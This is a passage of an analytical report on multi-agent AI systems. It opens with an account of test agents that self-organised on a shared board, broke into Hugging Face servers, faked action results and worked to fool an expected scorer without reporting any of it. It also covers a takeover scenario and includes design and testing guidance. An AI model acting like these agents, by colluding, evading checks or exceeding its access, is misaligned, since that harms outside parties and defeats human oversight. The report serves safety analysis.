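New agents found the board on their own while searching the package service for shortcuts. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one of them reasoned. Many posts were so compressed that a human could hardly follow them, but agents often understood them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models and had similar tasks. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on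 the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours the group could work out the flag for any task in the benchmark without exploiting anything. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI was not running that check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the scorer they expected. This was a correlated failure, as described in the previous section. More than a thousand agents did not correct the mistake because they had relied on the same paper and shared much the same model. Agents also normally shut down on submitting an answer, before they could report a score that would have exposed the mistake.

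A coordinator appeared about ten hours after the board's first message. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, and it asked for that agent's notes. OpenAI redacted part of the coordinator's name, so the investigators write it as PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE10841 handed over its files, and PHASEONE[big] began assigning work. The work included separate lines of research on how to swap impossible target programs for easier ones, falsify the record of an agent's actions, and interfere with the grading.

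PHASEONE[big] had no formal authority, but it kept good notes, ran for a long time and was willing to organise, and other agents mostly did as it asked. It sent hundreds of assignments, which made up about 20% of those on the board on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July. Recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that came from PHASEONE[big], either directly or through other agents. As it became less active, other coordinators took over, so the role did not depend on one agent.

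### Norms and sacrifices

The agents soon needed rules because they shared files and tools. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to object to a proposal and STOP to halt an activity, and they named an "owner" for each shared item. In one case, an owner stopped responding after a file its team needed disappeared. A teammate with a spare copy looked up how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent allowed about forty seconds for objections to a risky step, received none and went ahead.

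Other conventions spread by imitation. An agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent set one up, apparently independently, because the main listing had become too crowded. Others copied it. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

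Some agents risked their own task to help the rest. An agent could leave behind a small program to report how the scoring worked, but the agent would have shut down before any report arrived, and a fault in the program might make the agent fail its own task. Others disabled their own target programs to find out whether easier versions would replace them. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers who had little budget left. One agent agreed to try something that might crash it and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

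The agents' reasoning suggests why they agreed. Many had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have, and believed the imaginary scorer would fail them for it. They called this being "poisoned". Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 5% chance of passing. If its sacrifice raises the chances of 300 others by a tenth of a percentage point each, the group gains 0.3 expected passes and loses 0.05. One volunteer with a large budget reasoned similarly: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

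The sum makes sense only to an agent that counts other agents' scores as its own, which nothing in the task told it to do. Some volunteers also seem to have simply deferred to the group. One reasoned, "We should obey collective", and when it later tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its word. Agents could also act in their own interest. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs removed its own shortly before submitting because it judged the risk too high.

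### Who joined the attack and who refused

On 9 July PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain records of agents attempting similar tasks, and asked the board for a login. A day later an agent called 38148c found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Early on 11 July it found a flaw that made the company's servers reveal files, and that afternoon another agent ran commands on them. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single server process to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 server processes in all and downloaded four private code repositories.

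Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large part of the group, including the main coordinators of the attack, suddenly stopped running. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

About 1,200 agents used the board during the period, and about 700 took part in the attack at some point. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The other attackers, roughly 170 to 220, arrived later. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, give 533 as the number of attackers, which appears to be a misreading. They also infer that about 50 agents declined, but agents that didn't join may have run out of budget or stayed with their own tasks.

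Clear refusals were much rarer. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and kept away from it. Another continued the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Agents could also restrain each other. One proposed to the board that it email a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea after a second agent vetoed it as social engineering.

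Between three and six agents considered reporting the hacking, to a human or otherwise, but none did. That is less than half a percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report it and did not look for one. A few took their concerns to the board. The agents had developed ways to stop one another, but they treated the group, which included no humans, as the authority to consult.

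### What OpenAI noticed

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network, which they linked to an ExploitGym run using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had failed, and intruders had administrator control of it | Took it offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
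| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of a security incident | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | Investigated, stopped ExploitGym, and on 20 July found evidence linking its agents to the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the failure to warnings that the company missed or did not act on. Leech and Fraser place more weight on the failure to act, since OpenAI detected trouble three times and then dismissed it or failed to escalate it. This fits the events up to early July. Staff responded forcefully on 5 July but treated the problem as a break-in to one service. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Detection also failed during the attack itself. The alert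 that led OpenAI to its own agents came six days after the last significant activity against Hugging Face.

OpenAI had switched off several safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do at their most capable. The agents ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, the instructions OpenAI gives models in its products, or the second model that reviews risky actions. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. These results are preliminary and concern how a single model tends to behave, so they don't establish how a thousand models with a shared board would behave. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

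The board also outlasted the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator control. Wijk and colleagues also mention a later wave of agents that rediscovered the board and adopted its signing scheme. An operator who wants to break up such a group therefore has to deal with both its members and whatever they leave behind.

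### What the investigators could see

The METR and Redwood team spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The review's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's response, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' private reasoning to thirty snippets. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

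More data changed the findings considerably. The first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, while the final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90%. The team learned only from the final set that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their records.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available. Assuming a million tokens per transcript, though many were several times longer, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years. The team therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to search, classify and summarise them. It missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that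 they would have noticed. Their broad account of who sent what is fairly reliable because they could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages, with varying confidence, to an agent in their dataset. Their percentages for motives and intentions are less reliable.

### Answers or the scorer

Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents attacked Hugging Face to look in its datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR and Redwood disagree. In a statement quoted by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they point out that the agents could already produce the flag for any task. They say the main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could trick it.

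Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These categories overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt could reveal something about the scoring, and the team did not check the labels in detail. Even so, the classifications are strong evidence that most agents were not just looking for answers. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would have done little to discourage agents that already had them.

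The reports also seem to conflict on falsified records. OpenAI found that no attempt to manipulate the agents' actions affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had faked the result of an action. Both findings could be true if the agent made the computer return a false result and the log recorded that result accurately. Neither report settles the question. The fakes were small and obvious tests, and Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent rewriting earlier parts of its record. The agents' reasoning about concealment was mostly about automated checks and very rarely about people.

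A smaller discrepancy is in the number of credentials that 38148c found. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues count two. OpenAI's figure is probably more accurate, since the investigators relied on the companies for some of the attack's technical details.

### Training and bad company

OpenAI trains its models to start subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes this training also led agents to improvise other channels. In one training run for the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents weren't meant to have, rose sharply. In at least some cases, training also rewarded agents for results they had reached illegitimately, which made them more likely to do the same again.

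This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing two otherwise identical models with and without the subagent training. The model most involved is no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across test runs without permission, though less seriously. Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, so that case doesn't show whether subagent training is the cause. Anderson would find subagent training the less worrying explanation. If models instead learn to band together because it helps them succeed, dropping subagent training would not be enough to prevent it.

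It is also unclear whether the group made its members behave worse or only gathered agents that were already misbehaving. Anderson thinks the group probably made the problem worse, but notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. That selection explains who was on the board, but not why the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one of them confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files. Most of these agents had been on the board for hours without joining the attack.

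The agents may have changed their behaviour because others set an example or because the group had given them a tool that worked. One agent's reasoning contains both: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An experimenter could separate the two by giving lone agents the same tool, with no messages from peers, and counting how many used it. For now, the case shows that the group increased what its members could do and gave them reasons to go on, but not that it turned well-behaved agents into attackers.

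### Do self-formed groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of this kind will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they start from. The core of the argument has three parts, which Anderson calls formation, drift and selection, and loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on the risk of takeover by swarms of agents.

*Formation* means that ambitious agents are more likely to start groups. An ambitious goal takes more resources than one agent has, so the agent looks for help. The July agents looked for help when they got stuck, but they were stuck because their tasks were broken, and their goal was only to pass a test. Anderson expects that as models improve, the agents that still get stuck will be those with the most ambitious goals. That would follow only if broken tasks became rare, and OpenAI admits that it is hard to ensure every task in a large training run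 can be solved as intended.

*Drift* happens inside a group. If members sometimes pick up new goals, the more ambitious goals should spread, because they give members more reason to recruit others. In this case the agents' methods escalated from asking for help with one bug to controlling another company's servers, but their goal hardly changed. Leech and Fraser see signs of power-seeking because about two-thirds of the 100 joiners showed a general interest in infrastructure or credentials. However, those labels could overlap, and the scorer and the solutions together account for about 90% of the main motives. PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face's systems would lead to the test's target programs. When its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, though its transcript ends soon afterwards. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had good reason to stay. Still,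 a few days is a short time to look for drift.

In *selection*, attempts to remove groups leave behind the most persistent and best hidden ones. Anderson's example is the message board that came back after OpenAI cleared it, but this was a new group on a new board, and it was no more secretive than the old one. Anderson also writes that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it, whereas OpenAI's report shows that some staff had seen it in June. Training is a better candidate for selection because it can pass a rewarded habit on to later agents. Even then, it would favour persistence, and a persistent group can have a very modest aim.

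Anderson calls the evidence from this case mixed, which seems right. It supports the claims that stuck agents will look for one another and that this habit can survive a clean-up, but it offers almost no support for the claim that their goals grow. The group still did harm with a narrow goal, since it broke into another company to pass an exam.

### Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has since given a much starker personal view. Six months before July, the known cases of cheating involved single agents that edited a test or opened an answer file. Cotra feels that the change from those cases to July's events covered more than half the distance to a full AI takeover, which would begin inside an AI company. Another jump of the same size might lead agents to keep a hidden group running there. Later, more capable models could then join the group, and the company might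 hand over more and more of its work to systems the group controlled. Cotra expects agents to be capable of setting up such a group by about the end of February 2027, but this date is not a forecast for the takeover itself.

The "more than half" calls for caution because it is a judgement about a distance that nobody knows how to measure, and it extrapolates from one incident, in which OpenAI ran a huge number of persistent agents on partly impossible tasks with safeguards off. The agents' campaign faltered as soon as many of their runs ended, and they made little effort to hide from people. Cotra accepts the latter point but thinks they could easily have tried harder to hide if they had been worried about human investigators instead of an automated scorer. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to study because the July agents wrote their plans where OpenAI could read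 them, and a later group might leave far less evidence.

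## Deciding how much self-assembly to allow

OpenAI did not choose to let its test agents organise themselves in July 2026, so nobody had decided what the group could do or how large it could get. A company that deploys agents on purpose can decide both in advance, and it has three broad options: a fixed design, an orchestrator with limited freedom, or peers that organise themselves.

### What the overseer gains and loses

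In a fixed design, an engineer chooses the agents, their permissions and the links between them. The overseer can approve the interaction graph before the run, trace a fault to a known step, and rely on the same contracts in every run. But the overseer still can't predict what each agent will write, and the design can't adapt to cases the engineer didn't foresee. A fixed design suits repetitive work, such as checking invoices or producing quarterly financial reports.

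An orchestrator with limited freedom decides how to divide a task and how many subagents to start, but people set the list of permitted subagents, the budget, the maximum number of agents and the permissions that the orchestrator may pass on. The orchestrator can then fit the division of work to the task. The overseer doesn't know that division before the run, and may never learn what a subagent found if the orchestrator left it out of its summary. However, the orchestrator gives the overseer one obvious place to inspect or pause the work. This design suits tasks that can be split into parts but need a different split each time, such as researching a new group of companies.

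When agents organise themselves as peers, no single agent needs to hold the plan. They can follow unexpected leads, and the group can survive the loss of any member, as the July group did when its first coordinator became less active. But the plan may exist only in the messages between agents, so an overseer may have to read a great many messages to learn why an agent did something. Peers suit broad searches in which agents can work independently and something outside the group can check each result.

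### Groups and single agents on equal budgets

Many reports of successful groups of agents compare them with a single agent that used far less computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave both the same budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. In the independent design, the agents never communicate, and the system joins their answers without voting on them or checking them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralised design, peers debate until they agree. The table gives average success rates on five of the benchmarks.

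| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, even though every agent could already see the inventory.

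Groups also have fewer tokens for each turn. The budget averaged about 4,800 tokens per task, which gave a single agent roughly 670 tokens for each of its 7 or so turns, and a centralised group only about 170 for each of its 28 or so. A hybrid design, with an orchestrator and direct links between peers, took 44 turns. Overall, it did better than the independent design but no better than the centralised or decentralised ones. These budgets are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not hold for agents that work for hours.

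Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make things worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in a later check, but it fails on the office tasks in the table, where peers beat a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. The term behind the rule is also no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues allow for all their data coming from six benchmarks. The less surprising finding that groups do better on tasks that a single agent also does well still holds. The 45% figure is therefore a reason to try a single agent first, but not a reliable cut-off.

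There is a theoretical argument for starting with one agent, which Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set out. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that agents in a group would write from C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

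where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. A single agent that has C could always write M for itself and then do whatever the group would have done, so an ideal single agent is never worse.

In experiments on multi-step reasoning questions, a single agent with 500 tokens for thinking averaged 39.0%. Agents working in sequence averaged 37.6% and debating agents 38.0%. The groups scored higher than the single agent at 100 tokens, but that was too few for any of the systems to reason properly.

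The theorem assumes that one agent can hold all the material and use it perfectly. Tran and Kiela accept that groups may do as well as a single agent when that agent loses track of a long or cluttered context. A group can also read more than any one member could, which matters when searching fifteen software projects. This fits the earlier results of Li and colleagues, whose coding assistants did worse with subagents on the smallest programs and better on the largest.

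### Letting agents choose their roles

A group of agents can be free in some respects and not in others. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* compares four ways of organising agents. In the first, a coordinator assigns every role. In the second, agents work in a fixed order, and each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses a role or sits out. In the third, agents announce their intentions before choosing. In the fourth, they all choose at once, guided only by a history of earlier tasks.

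Agents did best when they acted in a fixed order but chose their own roles. On complex tasks with 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, this setup scored 0.875 for quality, 14% higher than the coordinator's 0.767. In a smaller trial with a weaker model, it scored 0.724, 44% higher than the 0.503 for agents that all chose at once. Those agents often picked the same role because they couldn't see what the others were doing.

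The experiment suggests that seeing finished work helps agents more than freedom to choose roles does. With the model GLM-5, letting agents choose roles freely in a different set-up lowered quality by about 10% compared with fixed roles. But when the same model's agents worked in a fixed order, quality was 12% higher than with a coordinator. The fixed order is also easier to oversee, because there is only one sequence to read. However, it is slow, because sixteen agents must work one after another, whereas a coordinator can set them all to work at once.

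An AI judge scored all of this work, and it may have favoured answers that looked thorough. Quality stayed the same as groups grew from 64 to 256 agents, but the tasks were easy, and groups of 64 already scored 0.96 out of 1. About 45% of the agents in the largest groups chose to do nothing. The extra agents did no harm on these tasks, but the result gives no reason to pay for them.

### How errors spread

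Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised groups 7.8 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. They attribute the lower figure for centralised groups to the checks an orchestrator makes before it combines results. The amplification figures estimate, from records of the runs, the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how many more wrong answers the agents gave. Based on the paper's average success rates, independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralised groups, the ratio to single agents was 1.01. The amplification figure also did not predict success by itself once Kim and colleagues had controlled for other features of the designs.

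The independent design was also unusually weak because nothing compared the agents' answers. A vote, or a test that rejects faulty code, would add a check without letting the agents communicate.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error as an infection that passes between agents. While few agents have the error, its spread follows

s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t),

where s(t) lists how likely each agent is to hold the error at step t, I is the identity matrix, and A records which agents are linked. β is how readily an error crosses a link, and δ is how readily an agent drops it. The error grows if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of A, measures how well connected the group is. For a hub linked to four other agents, ρ(A) = 2. For five agents that are all linked to one another, ρ(A) = 4. If δ is 0.2, an error grows in the first group when β exceeds 0.1, and in the second when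 it exceeds 0.05.

By this formula, the fully connected group should be more vulnerable. But in the experiments, errors saturated quickly when they passed through a hub and built up more slowly in decentralised groups. Peers must therefore have been slower to adopt each other's errors, or quicker to drop them, than agents taking instructions from a hub.

This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' ranking, but the effect of an error depends on where it starts. An orchestrator that checks results can stop a subagent's mistake, but it passes its own mistakes to every subagent as instructions. A centralised system therefore also needs a check on the orchestrator, such as a second model that reviews the plan before any subagent starts.

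### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a much larger trial. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. Running Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens. Independent agents running the same model, each assigned a section of the code, found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens.

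The group found 12.7 times as many flaws as the independent agents but used 4.2 times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many per token. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Counting only the flaws inside those directories reduces the group's per-token advantage to about 1.5 times. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on that measure, which is reasonable because one of them found only 21 flaws.

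Most of the group's advantage per token, then, came from the agents' freedom to choose where to search. Independent agents allowed to search everywhere might have gained much of that advantage without a forum, but Anthropic did not test this. An overseer should know whether gains come from the wider search area or the shared channel, because the two carry different risks.

The forum may still have helped. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such coordination to outperform uncoordinated search in future. The group also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so it might be worth using both approaches on an important project. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a group running Claude Opus 4.8 in the same set-up found only 41 flaws.

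### Building a game together

An agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil another agent's search. To see how groups cope when members do depend on each other, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game. To add code, an agent proposes a change, which someone then has to merge into the shared version.

The share of proposals that agents merged fell steeply as groups grew for the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 proposals and closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. A high merge rate alone is poor evidence of teamwork, since Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and merged most of its work.

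Anthropic also varied the instructions. One version told the agents to form teams, another prescribed teams such as programmers and play-testers, and a third made one agent the chief executive. The instructions made little difference, but every version produced a bad game, so any benefit from better organisation may have been hard to see. Even so, an overseer should not rely on a role assigned in a prompt to control the agents. If only the chief executive agent has permission to merge code, it controls what gets merged even if the other agents ignore its role.

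### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest successful run to date solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people steered it. On 1 September 2026, staff launched groups of agents at every open Millennium Prize problem and several others. They decided which groups would try to prove that smooth flow always continues and which would try to disprove it. Agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but could communicate only within their own group.

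Nearly 100 agents settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents from the other Millennium problems to it and gave them the new result. They also switched the agents to a more fully trained version of the model partway through. Later they used OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

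Inside the groups, the agents exchanged ideas and pursued the mathematics themselves. OpenAI does not describe how they divided the work. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes effort took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

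That is about 8.5 messages a second. Reading each for ten seconds would take a person 7,500 hours, or nearly four working years. But nobody had to follow the discussion to trust the result, because GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is much less work than reading the messages.

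Few other tasks have such a check. A Lean proof also doesn't reveal what the agents did along the way, so OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation for that. The run shows that a very large group of agents can work toward a goal that people set. Whether talking to each other helped is unknown, because OpenAI did not give 130 billion tokens to agents working alone.

### Who should do the organising?

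In Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI services, people do most of the organising. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, very high capability is more likely to come from coordinating AI services with bounded tasks than from one all-purpose agent. A service that translates a contract or designs a circuit needs only the time and resources for that job, not a long-term goal or any knowledge of the larger project. People can decide which services to combine, inspect what passes between them and replace one that fails. If coordinated services can do everything a general agent could, there is little reason to accept the risks of building one.

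*The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the human part will last. Mollick, who has published research on management, had expected people to design organisations of agents much as they design companies, but now thinks the agents can mostly do it themselves. Mollick calls the structure that OpenAI imposed on the Navier–Stokes run "remarkably thin", which understates what the staff did, since choosing the target and passing on the earlier result may have been decisive. But if a few human decisions are enough for 10,000 agents, a company that approves every connection will be slower than its rivals. Bounded services can also combine into something dangerous, as the support agent and the mail agent did.

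Tomašev and colleagues write that a network of agents might be "a more governable substrate" than a single powerful mind. An operator can put a checkpoint between two agents, but not between two thoughts in one model. For example, the operator could stop agents that run code from directly calling agents that read private data, and send every such request through a monitored gateway instead. The operator could also limit how quickly agents create new agents.

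This advantage depends on knowing where the channels are, and nobody had planned the one that OpenAI's agents used in July. Tomašev and colleagues concede that the volume of interactions may make human checks impractical. Each agent is also an opaque model, so the operator has to manage the individual agents as well as the network.

Evans and colleagues want as much effort to go into building institutions for agents as into building the agents. They compare current training to a parent correcting a child, and think this approach can't extend to billions of agents. They argue that agents need well-defined roles like "judge" and "attorney", which allow a courtroom to work whoever fills them. They also want AI systems with different values to check one another. For example, a labour department's system might audit a company's hiring algorithm. They want people to keep a place in these institutions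 too.

The analogy is weakest where it treats the agent's identity as secondary. If the judge, attorney and defendant are all copies of one model, they may share a blind spot, and separating their roles protects much less than it would among people. Institutions can also serve bad ends. The July group used owners, vetoes and waiting periods to coordinate an attack. An institution for agents therefore needs real differences between the models that check each other, and a person whose decision the agents can't overrule.

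*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) makes the strictest proposal, which is that governments should outlaw large swarms. Davenport thinks agents need a human in the loop, and that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. Ten agents have 45 possible pairs, while 10,000 have about 50 million. Davenport also cites the economist Elinor Ostrom, whose work on shared resources stresses how much successful governance depends on easy monitoring. An inspector could also check a numerical limit more easily than judge whether a company's oversight is adequate.

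RISE, a Swedish research institute, describes control rooms that show people what they need to see and let them pause the work, so they don't have to follow every agent. Power stations and airports already depend on this kind of oversight. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) emphasizes the environment that agents share, which a limit on the number of agents would not change. Two agents are enough to leak a customer database, but even 10,000 may do no harm if their environment is sealed.

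A ban would also be hard to define. OpenAI launched its July agents as separate tests, so a law against deliberate swarms would not have covered them. A limit of ten agents would rule out ordinary work with coding assistants such as Claude Code, which can start far more subagents. The danger depends more on what agents can reach and whether anyone can check their work than on how many there are, though Davenport is right that nobody can supervise thousands of agents by watching them. A limit on numbers makes most sense where agents act directly on the outside world and each action needs a person's judgement.

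### A decision procedure

An overseer can work through four questions for each stage of a task.

1. Can someone undo a mistake before it does serious harm? If not, put the action in a fixed step that a person approves. Payments, public statements and the deletion of an only copy belong here. The work that prepares for the action can have more freedom.

2. What could the agents affect outside the system? Include anything they could reach through a shared service, even if nobody intended them to use it that way. If the overseer can't close or monitor those routes, self-organising peers are out, and an orchestrator should have a fixed list of helpers.

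3. How much do the subtasks depend on each other? If each step needs the result of the last, use one agent. If the parts are separate, use agents that don't communicate. If the parts have to fit together, use an orchestrator. Consider peers when nobody can say in advance where the useful work lies and there is a reliable check on the results.

4. How many decisions can the overseer review? If each takes three minutes, one person can make 20 an hour. Agents that each need two decisions an hour would then limit the group to ten. If each needs one decision every five hours, the same person could handle a hundred.

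If the answers point to different designs, the overseer should first check that a single agent with the same budget can't do the job, then choose the more restrictive design. The fourth question counts only the decisions agents bring to a person, so it doesn't cover agents that act without asking.

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to a new database. It can rehearse on an isolated copy filled with invented records, where mistakes do little harm. The programs that convert the records have to fit together, so an orchestrator can coordinate the rehearsal and start as many subagents as the budget allows. The real move affects customers and may be hard to reverse, so the company should run the tested programs in a fixed sequence and have a person approve the final switch.

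## Testing the assembled system before it is used

A company that rehearses a database migration on made-up records can learn how the orchestrator and its subagents behave together, which no test of a single agent would show. It can also learn whether its conversion programs work, as it could from ordinary software tests.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends testing the assembled system in a closed environment. The tester sets up all the agents and their infrastructure as they will be in use, and lets the agents interact for many rounds. The tester starts with few agents and few permitted actions, and adds more as confidence in the safeguards grows.

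Testing over many rounds matters because some failures take days to develop. Reid and colleagues describe such a failure in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, falsely claimed there was a list of 93 contacts. When o3 told another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as evidence that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. A test that stopped after the first exchange would have recorded o3's false statement but missed the long search that followed.

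Reid and colleagues also recommend deliberately introducing faults. The tester can remove a subagent, corrupt an intermediate result, delay a reply or make two tools contradict each other, then check whether the fault spreads through the group. Delaying a few subagents in a rehearsal would have exposed the problem in the seqtk run, where the main agent waited for all twenty.

The failures to look for depend on the agents' goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, agents whose goals differ but overlap fail to cooperate, and so miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, for example when sellers fix prices or agents help each other evade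 a monitor.

### Miscoordination

Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Both copies had the goal of clearing the road. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each trained copy followed its own rules correctly, so both would have passed if tested separately.

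Agents can also fail because they are too alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared codebase) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When agents in another experiment were told to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

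Identical choices do more damage when agents share something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue of limited capacity and gave them no other means to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The queue is a case of miscoordination if one company owns all the jobs in it, because the agents then share a goal and a rule about taking turns would benefit them all. If each agent cares only about its own jobs, it gains by breaking that rule, and the failure is a conflict. A tester should run both versions, because a rule that works in the first may fail in the second.

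### Conflict

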